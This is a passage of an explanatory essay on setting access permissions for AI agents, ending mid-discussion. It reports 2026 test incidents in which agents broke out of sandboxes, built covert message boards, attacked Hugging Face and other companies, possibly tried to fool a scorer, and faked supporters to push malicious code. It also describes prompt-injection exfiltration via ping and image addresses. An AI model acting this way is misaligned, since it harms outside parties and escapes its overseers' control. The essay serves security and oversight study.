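# Setting access permissions for software whose behaviour cannot be listed in advance

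## How access permissions are set, and what AI agents change

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or use a computer system's resources, such as files, databases, network connections and accounts with other services. Whoever runs the system, called the operator, records what each person or program may do, and software checks requests against that record. The practice developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. It now also has to cover AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as a web browser, a mail program or a command line. Permissions are ordinarily set on the assumption that someone can tell from a program's code what it could do before it runs, but an agent works out its actions while running.

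### The ordinary rules

A permission is an operation that a policy allows on a resource, such as reading one folder or writing to one code repository. A grant is a decision to give a person or program one or more permissions, with a scope and a duration. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the idea with an airline. Booking staff may make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names they can supply. Boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline might keep that list from booking staff so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

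Of the eight design principles in that paper, three matter most when an operator sets permissions. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing the exceptions. An operator who forgets to list a permission soon hears about it because the program that needs it stops working, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery, and reliably identifies who is asking. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings of possible trouble in a design and did not claim that following them makes a system secure.

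*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with machines whose users held different security clearances and any of whom might be hostile. Its central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with users and programs as rows, resources as columns and the allowed operations in the cells. The monitor has to resist tampering, run on every reference and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

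Anderson showed how one commercial system of the time, a Honeywell machine, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Any program exempt from the check is part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements as the rest of it, and an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was far too big to analyse completely. Engineers now call all the parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure its trusted computing base.

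According to the same study, existing equipment could support a secure query system, in which users could only look things up, provided the machine did nothing else, but not a secure system in which users wrote their own programs. This distinction matters a good deal for agents. Anderson noted that in some Air Force applications the nature of the job limited what users could do, which reduced or avoided the security problem. Security in those cases depended partly on a limit that nobody had written into the permission system.

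### A threat model for an invoice program

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, what threatens it, and how harm could reach it. Microsoft has had a documented method since 1999, which Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes in four steps: draw a diagram, list the threats, choose mitigations, and validate the result. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, applies the method to a system that collects accounting files from a sales force.

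Suppose a company receives invoices as PDF attachments, which its mail system saves to a folder. A program opens each file, extracts the order number and the amount, looks up the matching purchase order in a database, and adds a line to a payment list. A clerk reviews the list each afternoon and releases the payments.

The analyst first draws a diagram of the data flows. The invoice program is a process. The folder, the order database and the payment list are data stores. The mail system, the purchasing system and the clerk's payment screen are external entities, outside the analyst's control. Arrows show what moves between them. Every store needs both a writer and a reader on the diagram, so the analyst has to include the purchasing staff and consider that an insider might enter a false order.

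The next step is to identify the trust boundaries, the places where the two sides have different levels of privilege. One lies between outside senders and the invoice folder, since anybody can send a PDF. Another surrounds the payment list, because a line on that list can lead to a payment.

The analyst then checks the diagram against STRIDE, a checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All six threats apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities.

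| Category | Threat in the invoice system | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger sends an invoice in a supplier's name | Pay only to the bank account on the purchase order |
| Tampering | An employee alters a line on the payment list | Let only the program add lines |
| Repudiation | A clerk denies having released a payment | Keep a log that staff cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | A competitor obtains the prices in the order database | Block outgoing network connections |
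| Denial of service | An enormous file halts the program at the end of the month | Limit file size and processing time |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed PDF exploits a flaw in the file reader and runs the attacker's code | Patch the reader; give the program its own account with few permissions |

A first analysis can miss attacks. In the sales example of Hernan and colleagues, a list of standard questions revealed that a salesperson could submit a valid file twice and collect credit for both, which the earlier analysis had overlooked. The invoice program has the same weakness until someone makes it reject repeated invoice numbers.

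Last, the analyst grants the program only the access its code needs, which is to read the folder, read the order database and append to the payment list.

### Where the analyst relies on the code

The diagram already depends on the code being fixed. Shostack's table of diagram elements defines a process as "Code", and the analyst learns which arrows leave the invoice program by reading that code or asking whoever wrote it. No arrow runs from the program to the purchasing system's user accounts, because no line of code touches them. STRIDE covers only the arrows in the diagram, so the analysis misses the threats associated with any arrow that isn't there.

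The treatment of the invoices depends on the same assumption. A supplier can type anything into a PDF, but the program copies out only an order number and an amount, and the rest of the text doesn't affect what the program does next. The exception is a flaw that lets an attacker run new code inside the process, so elevation of privilege has its own row.

The analyst works out which permissions the program needs from the operations its code performs. The code also limits the harm from grants that are too wide, as real ones often are. If the mail service offers a single permission that covers both reading and sending, the analyst can grant it with little worry, because the program contains no instruction that sends mail. The code keeps the program's behavioural envelope, the set of all actions it might take in use, much smaller than its permissions allow. Excess permissions become dangerous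 mainly when an attacker breaks in.

The last step is validation, and Shostack's checks include whether the final diagrams match the final code. Part of the analysis would still hold without fixed code, because a stranger can forge an invoice no matter what reads it, and the method already assumes that anything beyond a trust boundary may behave arbitrarily. The analysis of what is inside the boundary does depend on fixed code.

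### An agent in place of the program

Suppose the company replaces the program with an AI agent and instructs it to process this week's invoices. The analyst can still draw the folder, the database and the payment list, but the data that moves between them now depends on which tools the model calls, in what order and with what arguments. The model chooses these during the run. It can also use the permission to send mail, which the program had but didn't need. If the agent finds a wrong amount, it might reasonably write to the supplier to ask about it, and might quote the purchase order, including prices. The prices would then leave the company without a break-in or a malfunction in the usual sense.

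Microsoft has acknowledged the break with its older method, which evolved around deterministic software with known code paths. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* likewise describes conventional trust boundaries as fairly static, while an agent's depend on how the model behaves at run time.

An attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exploited this difference. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes it among eleven attacks on working agents. Claude Code needed human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it could run `ping` without asking. That command tests whether another computer responds, and it begins by looking up the computer's name. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put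 them into the computer name it gave to `ping`, and the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. Permission to run `ping` is safe for a script whose programmer fixed the address in advance, but here the agent chose the address while it was running.

The same paper gives a simpler example that involves no attacker. GitLab is a service where programmers store code and discuss numbered issues. A user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may not access anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. When the user then types "summarize issue 745 for me", the agent needs to read the discussion and no longer needs the comment box.

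Nobody could have written either policy before the request arrived. If an operator grants both permissions for the whole session, as many would, an agent whose only job is to summarise can also post under the user's name. With an Android app, the developer selects permissions from a fixed set, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to find out whether the app needs them. With the browser agent, the analyst has no such code to inspect, only a request in ordinary language that may change a minute later.

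Switching from one policy to the next is also awkward. The system can wipe the agent's working context and derive a new policy from the new request, which is secure but discards what the agent had learned. If the system keeps the context, it infers the next policy partly from the comments on the issue page, which other people wrote. Google's *Focus on Agents* recommends least privilege as an upper bound on an agent's permissions, with the privileges in use adapting to the query and to trusted context. That goal seems right, but it leaves open how to compute the adaptation safely.

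### Four difficulties

Christodorescu and colleagues treat this task-specific policy as one of four difficulties in applying classical security to agents. It is arguably the hardest of the four to resolve, because the operator could not list an agent's needs in advance even if the model never made a mistake.

The trusted computing base also becomes probabilistic. Hardware can block code from running in a writable area of memory every time, whereas a model trained never to do something refrains only with some probability, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better than chance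 by using optimisation methods to search efficiently for inputs that look benign but cause a violation.

The natural response is to keep the model out of the trusted base and have ordinary deterministic software check its actions, as a growing body of work does. This is a good approach, with two conditions. First, the agent must not be able to tamper with the checking software, a requirement Anderson set out half a century ago. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, failed to meet it because the agent could edit its own settings file, and injected instructions could make it add commands to the list that ran automatically. Second, the software needs a policy to enforce, and if a model infers that policy from the user's request, security depends on that model again.

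Designers also have to decide where to check permissions. Android checks them between an app and a protected service, where a request to read the contact list is recognisable as such. A browser agent, however, may emit only clicks and keystrokes. A click that posts a comment differs from one that closes an issue only in its position on the screen, so a rule about clicks is close to useless and breaks when the page layout changes. A rule about intentions, such as doing only what the user asked, gives the software nothing definite to test. Some researchers have moved the check to the web requests that the clicks produce, where the actions have recognisable names.

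The remaining difficulty is that the data an agent reads can contain instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, to redirect the agent. A filter that stopped agents from ever acting on what they read would prevent this, but it would also remove most of their usefulness, since tool documentation works by changing what an agent does. In the GitLab case, an agent summarising issue 745 may discover that the issue depends on another and summarise both, which would probably please the user. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the triggering text came from and how far it changed the task.

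They compare the problem to web pages, which load other people's code all the time. Browsers can manage this because each script normally comes from an explicit address and runs under restrictions on what it can access. An agent has no comparably reliable way to tell where a sentence in its context came from, and training a model to rank some instructions above others makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. This is a serious problem in the invoice case. The old program ignored a line in a PDF saying that the supplier had changed banks, but an agent may act on it, and sometimes the supplier will in fact have changed banks.

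### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An agent with a command line resembles the user in Anderson's study who may write programs, and its job no longer limits what it can do. But Anderson had to assume a skilled user who was set on breaking in, whereas an agent may lack the skill, or have it and seldom use it that way. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, with good tools and enough computation. (Older writing on access control, including Saltzer and Schroeder's, uses the word differently, for an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use a resource.) Propensity is how often a model does something in given conditions, whether or not anybody asked for it. The invoice agent's capability determines whether it can find an unknown flaw in the payment software, while its propensity largely determines whether it acts on a false change of bank details. The European Union's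 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats the two as separate sources of risk. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives offensive cyber skills as an example of a capability and lawlessness as an example of a propensity.

Testers measure capability through elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, further training or more computation. A weak effort produces a low score even if the model is capable of more. Anderson made a similar argument about hired intruders, whose work could reveal flaws but left a system's security unknown if they failed to break in.

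Before giving the invoice agent access, an operator therefore has to answer two questions that did not arise with the old program. The first is what will limit how the agent uses its permissions, since code no longer does. The second is how capability tests should affect the decision to grant access, given that a poor score may result from a weak model or a weak test.

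## How test agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute exceeded their intended access

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, disclosed that agents under test had attacked, or tried to attack, people and companies that had no part in the tests. Most of the tests measured hacking skill. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides secret text on a simulated machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. To see the models' full capability, the testers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and let the agents run for many hours.

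Each operator also had to decide what else an agent could access while it worked. OpenAI relied on a barrier that its agents were able to break. AISI gave its agents more access than it intended. At Anthropic, the permission on record differed from the one in force.

### A barrier weaker than the agents

OpenAI ran its agents in containers, isolated compartments on shared machines, with a command line and other programming tools. The containers used for hacking tests had no direct connection to the internet. Because programming constantly requires packages of ready-made code, OpenAI let the agents fetch them through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which was hosted inside OpenAI's research network. Many containers logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials. OpenAI has since described these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, "based on OpenAI's understanding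 of the threat at the time".

That arrangement was safe only if the service could withstand attack by its own users and agents could not use it to reach one another. The second condition failed even without an attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the service does not keep its users' activity apart. An agent with only the permissions needed to install a package could therefore leave messages for others, so OpenAI had in effect granted a communication channel without listing it.

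The early warnings came from training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get online through the package service, and left a stray file there. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

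The activity went on through June. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator's rights over the package service. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to that test. They saw the agents using the service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Heavy use by the agents crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. The incident response leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

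The July repairs closed particular holes, but agents that could find new ones still used a shared service with a route to the outside. The delay since May did further harm, because OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later activity while the message board and the internet route existed. OpenAI believes that this training rewarded improvised communication between agents and probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in the July tests.

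Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, suffered most of the harm. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used login credentials that users had accidentally published, and flaws in the platform's systems, to run commands on 41 of the live server instances that handle its datasets. They obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also entered a customer's application at one outside company and a user's account at another, and attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

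Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

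Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and a day later responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

Agents that called a task impossible were often right. The test set, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each asking the agent to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. For some of the unsolved tasks, nobody could exploit the specified flaw in the intended way. Agents also joined the board more often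 when OpenAI let them reason for longer. They may well spend longest on the tasks they cannot solve, so it is hard to separate the effect of impossibility from that of time.

The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it into passing agents whose tasks had no solution. This view is a judgement about a very large and messy record, and the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In both accounts, the agents had given up on the assigned method but kept pursuing the score.

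### Access wider than the intention

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they did not have to break through a barrier to get online. It wanted to measure what a model could do in the position of a capable human attacker, who could look things up and download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

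AISI gave the agents more access than it intended them to use. OpenAI (2026), in its own account of the tests, explains that AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. The prompt named those networks and put several systems off limits, but it did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is training to behave as people intend, needed to be told. AISI's intended limit therefore depended on how the models tended to behave.

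That limit failed in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, nearly all by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These were not independent trials. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. The five remaining models averaged only about nine runs each, so their clean record is weak evidence that they would behave better.

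In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the change and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

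The runs began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's systems, as AISI had no monitoring of the test itself for actions outside its scope.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". OpenAI had given it a recent reason to do so by announcing the Hugging Face intrusion four days before AISI's runs began. Willison (2026), a software developer, was surprised that AISI had used no network restrictions in these tests, but found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. His criticism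 of the access seems fair, but the outcome was less inevitable than he suggests, since most runs with the same access, including most of those by Mythos 5, went as intended.

Here too, some tasks were faulty, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

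AISI researchers later replayed the most serious case in simulation to find out what would have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly in the same circumstances, it generally answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

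An explicit prohibition therefore made a large difference, but it was no substitute for a technical control. AISI's original prompt had no such prohibition for the open internet. An operator would normally put this instruction in the main prompt, where it might have more effect than in a summary. The gap between the model's answers and its actions also matters when deciding on access, because a model that correctly explains why an action is forbidden may still take it in the middle of a task.

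### A configuration that did not match the record

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for tests in which a model had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. In September it added a fourth incident, from a seventh run.

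All four incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security testing company. Anthropic's prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular said it had provided the access "unintentionally". An OpenAI model tested by Irregular also got online through a misconfiguration and broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target.

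| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
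| Internal research model | 1 | It could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The tests depended on the written description of the environment being true, and it was not. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. The prompts did not state which systems were in scope, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to step in.

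These incidents also went unnoticed for much longer than the others. The one involving Opus 4.6 happened in January but came to light only in August, because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected anything. The connection was already open, so there was no escape that might have set off an alarm. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no other case as severe.

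Anthropic's explanation changed considerably during its investigation. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so they treated what they found as part of the exercise, which Anthropic considered "arguably" reasonable. The company was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, the internal one, had stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

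By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it set out in detail in September. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for a narrow task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

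The revision is based on experiments in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the surrounding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. When researchers restarted the run from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

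Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For that model, at least, accurately stating what it was permitted to do might have prevented some of the damage.

I would not conclude from the September account that the July one was simply wrong.

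Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The harm required both the open connection and the model's behaviour.

### One check, three results

If someone had tried to open a public web page from each test machine before the runs began, the page would have loaded at Anthropic and exposed the error. It would also have loaded at AISI, as the institute intended. At OpenAI it would have failed to load, and the operator would have wrongly concluded that the agents could not get out.

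OpenAI needed a barrier designed for an opponent that could discover new flaws, and a way to detect attempts to breach it. AISI needed to limit its agents' connection to the downloads the task required. Stronger isolation would not have helped there, because the agents stayed inside their virtual machines and used a connection they were allowed to use. Anthropic had chosen a sensible permission but needed to verify that it was in force. All three have since changed how they build and monitor test environments.

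Clearer instructions might well have restrained Opus 4.7, and they would probably have reduced the attacks by Mythos 5 without ending them. They would have helped least at OpenAI, where agents wrote that an action was out of scope and then took it.

The cases overlap somewhat. OpenAI's shared credentials also violated least privilege, because they let agents that were supposed to be isolated write to the same place. AISI's faulty prompts were a mismatch between the record and the facts, though about the task rather than the network.

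### What the tests imply about ordinary use

These incidents may not predict how commercial products will behave, mainly because the test agents ran without safeguards that those products have. OpenAI later found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in production. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its programming product would have blocked two of them. These results are encouraging, but both companies obtained them from incidents they already understood, and OpenAI calls some of its findings preliminary. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted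 the model's claim to be in a simulation.

Such safeguards should reassure an operator only if they are running. Some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 for real work without its cyber filters, so their situation is closer to the tests than an ordinary customer's.

The task also matters. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent is told to attack something, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about situations other than hacking exercises. OpenAI's May incidents are some evidence against Anthropic's view. Those agents were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein file, and they began probing the package service because something they needed was missing, a common problem in ordinary office work. However, they were still in training and lacked the safeguards of a finished product.

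The published rates also do not transfer from one setting to another. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two groups used different scenarios and counted different things, but the gap between their results for the same models is so wide that neither figure for Opus 5 can serve as an estimate of what it would do with a company's mail server.

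Low rates are also hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. But a model's claim that its surroundings are simulated is a poor excuse for bad behaviour, since Mythos 5 made such claims while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful actions as important evidence even when the model claims that nothing is real.

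The incidents are much better evidence of what the agents can do than of how often they will do it. A filter might have stopped a model from using its ability to find an unknown flaw in a package service, but switching the filter off does not create that ability. An operator who gives a comparable agent a command line cannot infer from these tests how often it will attack the systems around it, but should expect some barriers that are adequate for ordinary software to fail if it does.

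## Modelling threats by what an agent can reach

In threat models for ordinary software, engineers assume that the code limits what the program can do. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that this is not literally true, but relying on it mostly works well. Agents weaken some of the reasons it works, but not all of them.

### What nobody can read off the code

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it produces from which inputs. One such property is never ordering a payment to a stranger. The theorem shows that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

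Lecture slides from Brown University sketch a proof based on the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an engineer had a checker that could always tell whether a program would pay a stranger. For any program M, the engineer could write a second program that runs M, discards its output and then pays a stranger. The second program pays a stranger if and only if M stops, so the engineer could use the checker to find out whether M stops. No procedure can do that for every M, so the checker cannot exist. The argument does not depend on the action being a payment.

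Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that permissions are in general no easier to analyse than programs, even though a table of who may do what is much simpler than a program. Their model has a matrix like Anderson's and a fixed list of commands that change it. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys a row or column. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it. Commands contain no loops or arithmetic. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that lacked it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current matrix, could leak a given right.

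Even this simple system can simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite set of rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a user in the matrix. Each user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Each user also holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the user at the head's position holds another that represents the machine's current state. Each rule becomes a command that replaces these rights with the next ones, and a further command creates a new user when the head runs past the end of the tape. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix follows the computation step by step. The right for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no procedure can decide for every machine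 whether that will happen.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that the theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of those who verify operating systems, because it only obliges them to work on restricted or individual cases. They solved one such case, in which every command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is. Banning the creation of new rows and columns also makes the question decidable, though the time needed probably grows exponentially. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. The 1976 theorem means that a designer can easily write rules that make the calculation impossible, but Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm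 Regained*, complain that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever do the calculation.

### What an agent takes away

Both theorems have always applied to ordinary software, so they alone cannot explain why agents are harder to control. The usual way round Rice's theorem is to accept a conservative analysis, which can show either that a program definitely lacks a behaviour or only that it might have it. The old invoice program definitely sent no mail, barring a break-in. For a program that sends mail only under complicated conditions, the result may be "might" even if those conditions never arise, which is inconvenient for the analyst but safe.

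Code also stays the same between releases, so a reviewer's findings hold until the next one. Its developers wrote it for a stated purpose, so the reviewer can call a permission excessive if that purpose doesn't require it.

With an agent, the only stated purpose is the user's latest request, as in the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues. Stability doesn't help much either, because the agent's actions depend on everything it reads, even if the model doesn't change for months. A good record on last week's invoices is therefore only statistical evidence about this week's.

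Conservative analysis still partly works because an ordinary program surrounds the model, holds its tools and passes text in and out. If that program offers the model no mail tool, the model cannot call one, whatever it has read. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a graph of the program's dependencies, then searches it for places where text from a prompt can flow to an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent supplies the tool's arguments. Where such a path exists, the analysis can show only that the call might happen, since the graph represents possible dependencies rather than an actual run. If an agent has a command line, the analysis shows that it might reach almost everything on the machine.

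### Permission and authority

An operator can assess the harm an agent could do without predicting its behaviour. The operator assumes that someone who wants to harm the company is making the agent's choices, and works out how bad the consequences could be.

Miller and Shapiro observe that formal work on access control had implicitly treated every program as hostile for thirty years. They considered this too pessimistic, because some programs exist to enforce limits on others. A sensible compromise for agents is to assume the worst of the model while relying on the known behaviour of the fixed programs around it. Harrison and colleagues already allowed for such trust in their 1976 paper. Before asking whether a right can leak, its owner removes from the access matrix anyone the owner trusts not to pass it on. An operator can remove well-tested payment software this way but has to leave the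 agent in.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission from authority. A permission lets a program act on a resource directly. Authority is the ability to cause effects, including through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although no list of permissions shows it. The invoice agent has no permission to release payments, but if the clerk releases every line on the list without reading it, the agent has authority to pay people. Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms.

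Miller's concept of authority covers only effects that the system's rules allow. An agent may also break the rules, so an operator needs the wider concept of reach, which is everything the agent can affect, whether by permission, through other services or by exploiting flaws it can find.

An agent's effects can go well beyond what its permissions were meant to allow, even without a break-in. *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's talk for security engineers, describes a real attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot in 2025. Researchers at Aim Labs prepared an email containing invisible instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of recent mail, Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image, and the user's browser sent the text out by trying to load the image. The mail system, the search, the model and the tools had each passed their own permission checks. A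 review that examines a system element by element, as STRIDE does, can approve all of them and miss the route by which the text got out.

To find such routes, the analyst has to estimate authority, and Miller compares several ways of doing so. Checking current permissions is trivial but misses everything indirect. The authority a program will actually end up with is the thing to know, but nobody can compute it without predicting behaviour. The practical course is to overestimate. The layout-only bound includes every effect that the arrangement of permissions leaves open, whoever does what. The behaviour-based bound drops the effects that the known behaviour of trusted programs prevents. In symbols:

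actual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ layout-only bound

If an effect is missing from either bound, the program cannot cause it, provided the trusted programs behave as the analyst assumed. The layout-only bound is easy to compute but makes many harmless arrangements look unsafe, so Miller prefers the behaviour-based one.

### The confused deputy

A program that holds authority from two sources can misuse the authority from one on behalf of the other. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' source code into machine instructions, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler could write debugging output to any file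 the user named, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

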